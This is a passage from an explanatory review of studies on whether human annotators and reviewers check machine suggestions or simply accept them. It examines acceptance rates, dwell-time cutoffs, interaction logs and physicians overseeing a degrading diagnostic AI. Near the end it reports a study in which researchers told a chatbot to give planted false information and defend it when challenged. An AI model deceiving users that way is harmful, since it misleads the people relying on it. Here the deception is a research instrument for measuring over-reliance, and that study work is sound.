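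It makes sense that right and wrong suggestions took nearly the same time, because checking a suggestion takes almost as much work as correcting it. To check the suggestion 869, an annotator has to find the right cell and read the correct value, 533. Correcting the suggestion then only requires typing three digits, and half of the participants didn't have to type them. However, differences between the tables could also have affected the times. Everyone saw the same suggestions on the seven scored tables, so the right and wrong suggestions appeared on different tables, and some tables take longer to read than others.

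Participants also sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on the first three tables to 48 on the rest. They could have become less careful within a few minutes, but they could just as well have learned where to look. The annotation tool didn't record the order of the tables, so Beck and colleagues couldn't test for a further decline.

### Pay, attitudes and the cost of rejecting

When people had to type the right value to reject a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong values but discarded fewer right ones. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% against 66%), but the regression found no difference. The same workforce can therefore have a higher acceptance rate on one screen than on another simply because rejecting takes more effort there. Before using one project's acceptance rate as the norm for another, a manager should check that rejecting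 is equally easy on both screens.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best on a hard task. The catch rates fit the last explanation fairly well, since a bonus wouldn't help people who had misunderstood a definition.

It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. This is a little surprising, because one might expect three errors in a row to make people more careful. Participants may have judged each table separately, or they may have already held firm views about AI that didn't change after only three tables.

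A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes corrected more suggestions, missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more right suggestions. Here, a lower acceptance rate did go with better checking. However, the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that the regression didn't capture. The participants who hadn't taken the survey, whom Beck and colleagues regard as typical recruits for an ordinary labelling project in the US, performed like the enthusiasts.

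The experiment is a poor model of a long labelling job for two reasons. Ten tables took about nine minutes, which is hardly enough time to become bored or complacent. The machine was also right on only six or three of the ten tables, depending on the group. No project would tolerate so many errors, and people who keep finding them have good reason to keep checking. Separately, no group worked without suggestions, so it is unknown how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

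### Clinicians with dozens of errors to catch

Four errors per person are too few to show differences between annotators. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied far fewer people, but followed each through about eight hours of work. Their 18 clinicians, most still in medical school, marked each phrase in hospital notes that named a symptom, drug, procedure or the like, and matched it to one of more than 400,000 medical concepts.

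In the second part of the study, most clinicians received notes in which the software had already marked many phrases and filled in a concept for each. About 15% of those concepts were wrong, or roughly 50 per clinician. The clinicians accepted over 99% of the suggestions in which both phrase and concept were right. When only the concept was wrong, the median clinician accepted it 17% of the time. In a group that also saw some badly chosen phrases, the median was 20%.

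The vast majority of annotators accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong concepts, but one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Skill didn't explain the difference, because in the first part of the study, when nobody had pre-filled notes, the person who later accepted 8% did worse than average and the one who later accepted 58% did better. Screening annotators with a blank form may therefore reveal little about how they will treat suggestions.

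Acceptance rates would have been a fairly good sign of rubber-stamping here, because the clinicians almost never rejected a correct suggestion. With 85% of the concepts correct, the acceptance formula gives an acceptance rate of about 87% for the median clinician and 93% for the one who accepted 58% of the errors. Over about 340 suggestions, that gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The most careful clinician would be at about 85%, too close to the median to stand out. On the emissions tables, where people often rejected correct values, a manager would have learned much less from the same calculation.

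Several clinicians sometimes accepted the same wrong suggestion. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the medical vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient whose heart condition was called apical ballooning. The screen showed each concept's category, and clinicians could press a button to see its definition. Levy and colleagues conclude that people made snap judgments based on the name. These clinicians probably looked at the suggestion, but too briefly to notice the error, which counts as rubber-stamping under the definition used here.

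People also miss errors more easily where the machine usually does well. In the first part of the study, clinicians chose a concept from a list of ten or searched for a better one. When the list lacked the right concept because the term was hard for the software, they searched 82% of the time. When the researchers had deliberately removed a right concept that the software would normally have found, they searched 73% of the time. They identified 53% of the concepts correctly on those terms, compared with 76% for clinicians who had an intact list or no list. So a person's catch rate on one set of errors may not predict their rate on another, even within the same task.

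Timing was more informative than in the emissions experiment. When the suggestion was right, clinicians took a median of 5 seconds to choose a concept, compared with 7 seconds for those who worked without suggestions. When it was wrong, they took on average 5 seconds longer than those without suggestions. The difference from the emissions task is probably that corrections took more work. A clinician who rejects a concept still has to find another among 400,000, so catching an error adds time. But the extra time comes mostly from making the correction, which an edit in the log would show just as well. It is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked the suggestions they accepted.

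Fast workers tended to make more mistakes. Some accepted suggestions in less than a second, and screen recordings showed that they first clicked quickly through the suggestions and then went back to read the rest of the text. One of the slowest clinicians, who took almost twice as long as the median, had the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong concepts. These times run from the click on a suggestion to the choice of concept, so they leave out any reading before the click. A clinician who has just read the whole sentence can properly accept "hypertension" in under a second. With so few clinicians, one or two unusual ones can also create or hide a pattern.

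Acceptance rates also miss phrases that clinicians overlook when the software makes no suggestion, a problem that Levy and colleagues consider more serious. Clinicians who received pre-filled notes marked a median of 58% of the phrases that the software had left unmarked, against 74% for those without suggestions. Yet in the exit survey, all the clinicians said that the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to find, so relying on their reports would have led to the wrong conclusion.

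### Physicians and a failing machine

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that malfunctioned more and more. Their performance fell as the AI became less reliable, even among those who had to make their own classification before seeing the AI's.

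Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the trial, that physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI's reliability went from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. A physician who accepted every suggestion would have matched the AI at each step, beating the average physician by about nine points at the start and getting every case wrong at the end. In the last block, every correct answer required rejecting the AI, so the physicians rejected its wrong advice in at least about 58% of cases. They clearly weren't rubber-stamping throughout, but the bad advice seems to have misled many of them.

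Some labelling projects try to prevent rubber-stamping by having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's suggestion. In the last block of the trial, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects people from bad advice.

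Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. If annotators are no more likely to notice, a manager who relies on them to report a drop in suggestion accuracy may keep using an outdated benchmark for some time.

The trial tested a single skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so some of the fall in accuracy there may come from confusing evidence rather than the AI's advice. In practice, a model rarely goes from 90% right to always wrong.

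### Subjective tasks and the unassisted group

These experiments all need an answer key. Subjective tasks don't have one, so researchers use the comparison described earlier, with a group that works without suggestions, to see how often annotators would have chosen the machine's label anyway.

Schroeder and colleagues asked crowdworkers to read quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston and choose the themes that applied to each, such as mistrust of vaccines or fear during the pandemic. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by a language model. These labels appeared as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

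The full text of the paper gives 410 annotators, while the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350. Both give about 7,000 annotations. The design matches the smaller number, since seven groups each labelled 200 quotations five times, making 7,000 annotations, which takes 350 people at 20 quotations each. The larger number may include people who did only part of a batch, because the researchers had to reassign some of the work.

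For each quotation, a label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of five annotators picked it. The crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the New York conversations when annotators saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they did. All five annotators agreed with the model on 8% of its labels without suggestions, and on 38% when the form had the answers highlighted.

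The suggestions changed the findings as well as the agreement. The crowd found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 quotations when working alone and in 19 with text suggestions, so someone studying why people got vaccinated would have drawn a different conclusion. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

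Checking average dwell times for suspiciously fast work would not have revealed that the suggestions changed a large share of the labels. For the New York conversations, annotators without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per quotation. The groups with suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds, possibly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions did no worse on the two simple test questions in each batch, so most of them were apparently paying attention even though the suggestions swayed them.

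The comparison can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. A model may suggest a theme that people overlook, and a reader who sees it pointed out may sincerely agree. The comparison also can't identify who was swayed.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports an older and much smaller experiment, whose design makes it easier to compare each person's work with and without suggestions. Four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with a model's topics on display. Average agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, measured by Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. Average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute.

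Choi and colleagues point out that agreement and speed tended to rise together. That is true of the averages, but the individual results, rounded here, look different:

| Expert | Agreement alone | Agreement with suggestions | Words per minute alone | Words per minute with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 69% | 110 | 130 |
| Second | 37% | 71% | 92 | 215 |
| Third | 60% | 62% | 87 | 330 |
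| Fourth | 29% | 84% | Left out | Left out |

With suggestions, the third expert worked almost four times as fast but agreed with the model hardly more than when working alone. The first expert worked only slightly faster but agreed with the model much more. An auditor going by speed would have picked out the third expert, whose agreement with the model changed least. The researchers left out the fourth expert's speed because of interruptions.

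Each expert had different interviews in the two conditions, though, and one interview may have been easier or a better fit for the model's topics. With four people and four interviews, the experiment can't separate the effect of the interview from the effect of the condition. The table shows that speed and influence need not go together, but not how often they diverge.

### Faster work with heavy editing

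A pilot study of video labelling shows that people can save time while changing most of what the machine proposes. Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 18 volunteers the task described earlier, marking events in footage and calling them normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled ten clips, five with suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or about 23%. The plausible range for the saving was wide, from 12% to 33%, and more than a quarter of the annotators were no faster with suggestions.

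The annotators accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57% (many segments had more than one kind of edit). A shorter time in this study didn't mean that people were accepting the suggestions without checking them. Annotators reported that the suggestions mainly saved them from deciding how to divide up the clip initially.

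Still, they never deleted a suggested segment. Perhaps every segment contained something worth marking. Or perhaps people adjusted the segments without asking whether each one should be there, in which case an edit log would make them look more independent than they were. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that active editing doesn't rule out anchoring.

Their other evidence is inconclusive because the clips have no objectively right labels. Assisted and unassisted annotations matched a reference about equally well, but the researchers built that reference from all six annotations of each clip, including the one under comparison and those made with suggestions. If the suggestions had shifted people's labels, they would have shifted the reference too. Annotators agreed slightly more when they had suggestions, mostly about when events started and ended, while the variety of labels stayed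 almost the same. This is consistent with suggestions mostly removing random differences in timing, but a study of 18 university volunteers and one model is weak evidence about labelling in general.

### Acceptance as a sign of usefulness

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) proposed the acceptance rate as a measure of how useful suggestions are. Their annotators marked the steps of reasoning in texts by medical and teaching students, and accepted 56% of the suggestions in the medical texts and 54% in the teaching texts. Many of the rejected suggestions were wrong only about where a passage began or ended. The researchers concluded that the suggestions made a difficult task easier.

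That reading is reasonable if annotators followed their instructions and accepted only what they would have marked anyway, but the acceptance rate can't show whether they did. An accepted suggestion counts the same whether it saved a careful annotator some typing or led a hurried one to drop a better answer. A more persuasive model would therefore appear more useful on this measure, even if it were no more accurate.

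Schulz and colleagues had a better test of influence, because two annotators in each field never received suggestions. When suggestions were shown, the annotators who saw them agreed with the model more than the others did, by about 0.1 on Krippendorff's scale. The researchers judged this bias negligible, partly because an annotator with suggestions and one without agreed about as well as two without. They may be right about their own annotators, but with only two or three people in each group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

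The same small numbers make their time savings hard to interpret. In the medical texts, annotators with suggestions became 35% faster than in an earlier round, while those without became 21% faster. But one of the two annotators without suggestions became 36% faster, presumably through practice, a bigger gain than two of the three annotators with suggestions achieved.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a study led by a different Beck, had students label tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. Two of the three groups saw a model's suggestions. The researchers expected acceptance to keep rising if students were coming to trust the model too much. Over two rounds, it went from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in the other, and the researchers concluded that the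 students remained critical.

A level rate suggests that trust wasn't growing, but it doesn't show that anyone was checking, since a student who rejected three suggestions in ten at random would also have a level rate. The corrections are better evidence of checking. Many followed a sensible pattern that random rejection wouldn't produce, such as changing "neutral" to "unrelated" for a tweet about a model who wore a protective suit on a trip.

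The researchers also mixed in 60 tweets that experts had already labelled. Students without suggestions got 71% of them right, and the two groups with suggestions got 91% and 83%. But these tweets came from the set that the researchers had used to train the model, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time in one group and 94% in the other. On tweets held back from training, the model had been right only 68% of the time. Only two to four of the suggestions for the 60 tweets were therefore wrong, too few to show whether students caught the model's errors.

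One student accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet on average, while all the others took at least seven seconds. The researchers assumed that this student's labels were faulty and removed them. The high acceptance rate and short times were both signs of rubber-stamping, and the student could hardly have read the tweets at that speed. However, accepting every suggestion on the 60 expert-labelled tweets would have given the student a score of about 94%, well above the group's average of 83%.

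## Studies of timing and interaction logs

The student who accepted nearly every tweet suggestion in under a second was easy to detect. Most annotators who accept suggestions without checking them take longer than that, and some careful annotators are very quick. A manager who wants to use dwell time therefore has to choose a cutoff below which an acceptance is treated as suspiciously fast.

### Turning a dwell time into a flag

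The simplest limit is a minimum time based on reading speed. If an item has 100 words and the manager assumes that nobody reads more than 400 words a minute, any answer in under 15 seconds is suspect. This makes sense only when annotators have to read the whole item. On the emissions screen they need only one row, one column and a few rules, so a word count would set the minimum too high.

Even when a task requires reading everything, a minimum time may flag someone who is doing the work properly. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of short stories, about 1,000 words per pair, and gave six judgments on each pair. The median time was 5.2 minutes, but one annotator's median was 108 seconds, which is over 550 words a minute even if the judgments took no time. A minimum based on 400 words a minute, or about 150 seconds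 per pair, would have flagged more than half of this annotator's work. The researchers kept the data because the annotator was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace.

They also found that dropping this annotator moved the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, compared with up to 4.1 for some slower annotators. This isn't very reassuring, because dropping someone who clicked at random could have a similarly small effect. The seven annotators together preferred the reasoning models' stories in 55.2% of votes, and dropping one who had clicked at random would have moved that figure by about 0.9 points. The task had no right answers, so the check can't distinguish an expert reader from someone who skimmed.

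Another common limit is two standard deviations from the mean. In *DialCrowd 2.0*, Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022) describe a crowdsourcing toolkit that flags work this far from the other workers' average time. They suggest that very short times may indicate a bot and very long ones a worker who doesn't understand the task, but they don't test how often the flags are right.

When work is fast, a rule that flags times more than two standard deviations below the mean often can't flag anyone. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelling texts for attempts at social influence took 6.56 minutes per text on average, with a standard deviation of 3.99, so the limit would be minus 1.4 minutes. Labelling times are skewed, with many short times and a few very long ones. Taking logarithms first mostly fixes this, and would put the limit for these texts at about 1.7 minutes. But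 on a log scale the rule flags roughly the fastest 2% of work whether or not anyone is rubber-stamping. If many people are, they lower the average, which also lowers the limit.

A third option is to set the limit at a fixed fraction of the item's usual time. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a rule from educational testing that counts an answer as rapid if it takes less than 10% of the item's average time, with the limit capped at 10 seconds. For an emissions table that takes 50 seconds on average, the limit would be 5 seconds. Few careful annotators would answer that quickly, but the rule would miss someone who glanced at the table for six seconds and clicked "Correct".

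A manager can also calculate a limit from the recorded times instead of choosing a fraction. The usual method assumes that the times come from two groups, fast guessers and people who work on the item, and that the logarithms of each group's times follow a bell curve. The software fits both curves and puts the limit at the dip between the two peaks, so it gives no limit if there is no dip. In *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) tried this on 98 multiple-choice items that Finnish students answered in PISA 2022, an international school assessment, and got a limit for only 68 of them.

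On a labelling project, the distribution of times may have two peaks even when the annotator is careful, because correcting a suggestion can take much longer than accepting one. A manager should therefore fit the curves to accepted items only.

### A model with terms for the item and the person

All of these limits ignore who is doing the work. A more complete model has one term for the item and one for the person:

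log T = β − τ + error

Here T is the time, β is how long the item usually takes (on the log scale), and τ is how fast the person usually works. The error term covers ordinary variation. The software estimates every β and τ together from everyone's times, then looks for answers that came much faster than expected for that person on that item.

Suppose the typical annotator takes 16 seconds on a short emissions table, 40 on a medium one and 100 on a long one. The manager's raw cut-off is 10 seconds. Three other annotators have these times (all invented):

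| Annotator | Short table | Medium table | Long table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical annotator | 16 s | 40 s | 100 s |
| Fast expert | 7 s | 22 s | 49 s |
| Usually careful, skips the long table | 15 s | 42 s | 12 s |
| Never looks | 7 s | 8 s | 7 s |

The raw cut-off flags the short table even though the expert checked it. It doesn't flag the long table that the usually careful annotator accepted without reading, because the annotator took 12 seconds, which is over the limit.

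The model classifies both cases correctly. In other work, the expert takes about half the typical time, so the expected time for the short table is 8 seconds. The actual 7 seconds is 0.13 lower on the log scale. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, this is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is not unusual. The usually careful annotator works at typical speed, so the expected time for the long table is 100 seconds. The actual 12 seconds is 2.1 lower on the log scale, or more than four standard deviations. A limit of three standard deviations flags the skipped table and none of the expert's tables.

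The same limit misses an annotator who accepts every suggestion without looking, because the model can't distinguish this person from a very fast worker. It estimates that the annotator works about 5.5 times as fast as usual and predicts times of roughly 3, 7 and 18 seconds. The 7 seconds on the long table is therefore less than two standard deviations faster than predicted.

But the expert took seven times as long on the long table as on the short one, while the annotator who never looks took the same time on both. So a manager should also check whether each person's times rise with the typical times for the items, preferably over a few dozen items because single times vary a lot. Holopainen and colleagues built the same difference into their simulations, where the times of students who tried depended on the item and the student, while rapid guesses followed one distribution for all students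 and items.

The check fails if most of the team is rubber-stamping, because the typical times come from the team's own logs. Those times would then be shorter and would differ little between short and long tables.

### Faults in the clock

Every method so far assumes that the logged time was spent on the item, which can be false for several reasons.

Idle time can make a rubber-stamped item look carefully checked, for instance if the annotator answers email in another tab and then accepts the suggestion unread. Some tools can record when a person leaves the tab. *MmmTurkey* (Dang, Hutson and Lease, 2016) describes one for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. But this record doesn't show whether the annotator was working, since a person may leave the tab to look up a definition or stay on it without reading.

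Breaks can also hide rubber-stamping, because they lengthen the time recorded for an item. Medians are safer than averages for comparing people, since a few very long times barely change them, but no summary of the times can be used to detect a rubber-stamped item hidden by a break.

Preloading can inflate logged times, because some tools fetch the next item while the annotator is still working on the current one. If the clock starts when the server sends the item, an annotator who spends 50 seconds on one table and 2 on the next could have 52 seconds logged for the second. Logged times are too short when people can read an item before the clock starts, as the clinicians marking hospital notes could.

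If a tool shows ten items on a page with one submit button and stores only submission times, all ten items get the same timestamp. Subtracting each time from the next gives one long time and nine zeros, so a manager who flags zeros as rubber-stamping will flag every reviewer. Only the total time for the page is meaningful.

Practice, like a clock fault, can make a fixed cut-off unreliable. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, people cut their average time from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes in a repeated round of labelling texts. Their agreement with one another hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.319 before and 0.327 after), so there is no sign that they sped up by being careless. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that professional translators checking machine translations sped up mostly in the first 15% of their work. A cut-off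 that a manager sets during training may therefore flag many more people a week later. Adding a term to the model for how many items the person has already done would help.

Familiarity may also lead people to stop thinking about their answers. In *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study*, young adults repeatedly answered the same questions on their phones. One participant reported finishing in 15 or 20 seconds "because it's just the same answers and it's the same questions". An efficient respondent could finish that quickly, but so could one who had stopped considering each question.

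### When the suggestion saves time

Managers often know how long a task takes from an earlier round without suggestions. Using those times to set a cut-off for rubber-stamping is risky, because a useful suggestion is supposed to shorten the work.

In their video study, Gutiérrez and colleagues estimated how much time suggestions saved. Their model of the logarithm of time had terms for the annotator and the video, much like the one above. The coefficient for having suggestions was −0.263, which means times were 23% shorter. The median annotator saved 35%.

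Suppose the old cut-off flagged the fastest 2.3% of careful work, and assume that the natural logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 0.5. If suggestions cut everyone's time by 23%, the same cut-off flags about 7% of careful work, even though nobody has become less careful. For an annotator whose time falls by 35%, it flags about 13%.

Lowering the cut-off by 23% would correct it on average but not for individual items, because right suggestions can save time and wrong ones can add it, as happened with the clinicians. The best source for new limits is a period of assisted work by people whose checking the manager has verified in some other way.

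The unit of measurement also affects how much faster people appear to work. Zouhar and colleagues had translators mark errors in translated passages, some of which software had already marked. With the software's marks, the time per passage fell only slightly, from 58 to 52 seconds, but the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, largely because those passages ended up with over three times as many marked errors. A manager who measured seconds per marked error would see people working more than twice as fast, although they spent nearly as long on each passage.

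### Rapid guessing in school tests

Researchers in educational testing have used time limits of this kind the longest, because many students have no reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. Some answer too quickly to have considered the question. Researchers can't observe guessing directly. According to *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, they infer it from students' reports of their effort, odd patterns of answers, or response times.

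The obvious way to check a time limit is to see how often the fast answers are right. If students are guessing among four options, about a quarter of their answers should be right. Some researchers also use accuracy to set the limit, choosing the latest time at which all the answers given so far, taken together, are no better than chance. Holopainen and colleagues could set a limit this way for only 64 of the 98 PISA items.

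*Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* reports that the option a rapid guesser picks seems to depend more on its position than on whether it is right. In the PISA data, fast responders avoided the first and last options on two items that Holopainen and colleagues examined closely. On a third item, which 32% of students got right, the fastest answers were right more often than slower ones. Rapid guessers can therefore do better or worse than chance, depending on where the test's designers put the right answer.

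The methods also give different limits. For one item with a median time of 40 seconds, the limits ranged from 7 to 159 seconds, and the highest would count most students as guessers. Holopainen and colleagues chose their example items to show the methods' strengths and weaknesses, so typical differences may be smaller. In their simulations, the two-curve method did well whenever it produced a limit, but they had generated the times from the same kind of curves that the method assumes.

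Other evidence suggests that very fast answers reflect low effort. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a measure called response-time effort, the share of items on which a student took long enough to have tried. Students who score lower on this measure tend to do worse on the test. Guessing would explain this, but students who find a test hard may also be the ones who give up.

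Leaving rapid guesses in the data can make estimates of a student's ability too high or too low. Weak students may guess right on items they couldn't have solved, while strong students may lose points by guessing.

This evidence doesn't carry over easily to machine suggestions. A student's guess is usually wrong, but a suggestion accepted unread is as accurate as the machine, which may be almost as accurate as a careful annotator. When the two are that close, a method that looks for a drop in accuracy among fast answers has little to detect. Holopainen and colleagues found that their own method, which picks the time limit that gives the most information about whether an answer is right, did worst when students who tried were right about as often as those who guessed. Looking only at wrong suggestions would restore the difference in accuracy, but the manager would have to know which suggestions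 are wrong.

### Speeding in surveys

Survey researchers also worry about people who answer too quickly. Because most survey questions have no right answer, researchers check whether fast respondents show other signs of carelessness. *Determining Survey Satisficing of Online Longitudinal Survey Data* lists several studies that linked speeding to straightlining (giving the same answer to question after question) and to picking whichever options come first. *Careless responding detection revisited* cites earlier experiments in which response times were very effective at separating careless from careful respondents.

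*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* tested a cutoff for response time using mood ratings that students entered on their phones. A student who feels anxious should usually not feel relaxed, but the two ratings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.04) in questionnaires completed at one second per question or less. Apparently, these students weren't reading the questions. The correlation is imprecise, though, because only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires were this fast.

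A limit strict enough to be convincing caught 0.13% of the questionnaires, so few that removing them could hardly change the study's averages. Another pattern, almost the same answer to every question, appeared in 1.2% of questionnaires, and in those the anxious and relaxed ratings rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.94). This correlation is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because it follows partly from how the researchers picked the questionnaires. If all of a student's answers are nearly the same, the two ratings have to match.

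Different signs of carelessness can also give conflicting results. *The benefits of in situ reporting* compared public transport passengers who answered surveys during their trips with those who answered afterwards. Passengers still travelling were less likely to speed through the questions (39.8% against 47.3%) but more likely to straightline (38.8% against 28.3%). People also got faster with experience. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of surveys each person had completed, the difference in straightlining disappeared and the difference in speeding became uncertain. A manager comparing a new team with an old one could easily mistake the speed that comes with experience for carelessness.

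### Speed and agreement in labelling

Labelling speed and quality can both change over time without being related, as a recent project shows. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets without machine suggestions. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Agreement also fell, from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

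Haste does not seem to have caused the disagreement. The biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and the biggest drop in agreement came between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off. The three also spent about as long on tweets on which they all agreed as on the others. Beck and colleagues likewise found a near-zero correlation between time and accuracy on the emissions tables.

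Abdulmumin and colleagues found that annotators' runs of identical labels grew longer in later batches, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which they interpret as a sign of autopilot. Chance explains some of this. About 43% of tweets in the finished dataset are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and labels in those proportions would form runs of about 1.6 on average in random order. The later averages are only slightly higher than that, although runs of five or more also became more common.

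The timestamps predicted agreement much better when the researchers compared them across annotators. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets where the first and last labels came more than a day apart. The researchers attribute the gap to scheduling, since the later batches ran into the students' exam season and stretched over weeks. Yet a quarter of the tweets fell into the one-minute group, which is a lot for three people who were supposed to be working separately. The tool hid their labels from one another, but they could have been sitting together and talking, which would also explain the near-perfect agreement.

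### From task fingerprints to trained judges

Because time alone gives so little information, researchers have also recorded what people do in that time. In 2011, Rzeszotarski and Kittur introduced task fingerprinting, which Dang and colleagues describe as logging clicks, key presses and other actions to capture how a worker completes a task. The aim was to learn what good and bad workers do differently, then use the difference to filter out poor work. This method requires known answers, or at least a trusted judgment of who the good workers are.

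According to Dang and colleagues, Kazai and Zitouni (2016) instead used a classifier that took trained judges' behaviour as the model of good work. Crowd workers and judges did the same three tasks while software recorded 160 features of their behaviour, such as the time between clicks and how often they resized the window. The judges worked on an in-house platform and the crowd on a commercial website, so some differences may have come from the platform rather than the quality of the work. Trained judges may also have habits that good amateurs lack. Dang and colleagues don't report how accurate either method was, so their account can't be used to estimate how many false flags such a system would produce.

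### Forecasters who copied the crowd

Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, studied something close to rubber-stamping. In their study, 547 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the probabilities of possible outcomes of geopolitical questions. Once a question had ten forecasts, workers could open a chart of the crowd's average forecast, and some copied that average.

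The researchers did not have the correct answers when workers submitted their forecasts, so they grouped workers by their clickstreams (the order of their actions and the time between them). They counted how often each worker performed short sequences, such as viewing a news article, pausing for less than a minute and making a forecast, then grouped workers with similar counts. This produced three large groups and 16 small ones, and the researchers pooled the small ones.

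One large group of 104 workers copied the displayed average exactly in 3.6% of forecasts, compared with 2.8% in another large group and 2.5% in the rest. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about one extra copied forecast per worker, since workers made about 100 forecasts each on average. Copying rates varied much more within the groups than between them, so membership in the suspect group is weak evidence about any one worker.

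The group's forecasts were also practically as accurate as everyone else's. That doesn't clear its members, since a person who copies the average will be about as accurate as the average. But looking at the chart wasn't suspicious either, because workers in all three large groups did so before about 96% of their forecasts. The action sequence that most distinguished the suspect group was viewing news articles, waiting between a minute and an hour, and then forecasting. If the group did this more than others, it looks more like research than copying. (The statistic that the researchers used shows that the group differed, but not in which direction.)

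Matsui and colleagues decided which group was suspect after comparing the groups' forecasts, and they didn't test the result on new workers. They also note that the log looks the same whether a worker is idle or reading about the question in another tab.

### Five patterns in work with a chatbot

The most detailed study of this kind is *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers told a chatbot to give false information and to defend it if challenged, and recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with it.

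In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival, once on the moon and once in a desert, with the chatbot available for only one of the two. For the moon, the chatbot ranked matches third, although experts ranked them last because there is no oxygen for them to burn. Participants also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 11 planted errors for the article and 20 for the trip. Participants could search the web for the trip but not for the article. Each task had a 15-minute limit.

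For the quiz, the measure of over-reliance was how much worse a person ranked the items with the chatbot than without it. For the other tasks, it was the share of planted errors in the final answer. Participants did worse on the quiz with the chatbot than alone, so the errors had an effect.

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and any pause of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, trained a neural network to compress each window into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar windows. Every window carried its owner's over-reliance score for the whole task. Of 154 groups, they kept 54, and 18 of those had unusually high or low scores. From these they described five patterns:

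| Pattern | Task | People who relied too much | People who relied less | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits | 32 or 36 |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page near the start | 22 (summary), 11 or 13 (trip) |
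| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Looked back for each item they ranked | Read the reply, then ranked the items alone | 24 or 25 |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages | Clicked on exact spots and made small edits | 34 or 36 |
| Pausing before a question | Quiz | Paused for a long time, then wrote and revised a question to the chatbot | Pattern absent | 9 |

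(Where the table gives two numbers, the paper's own table and text differ.)

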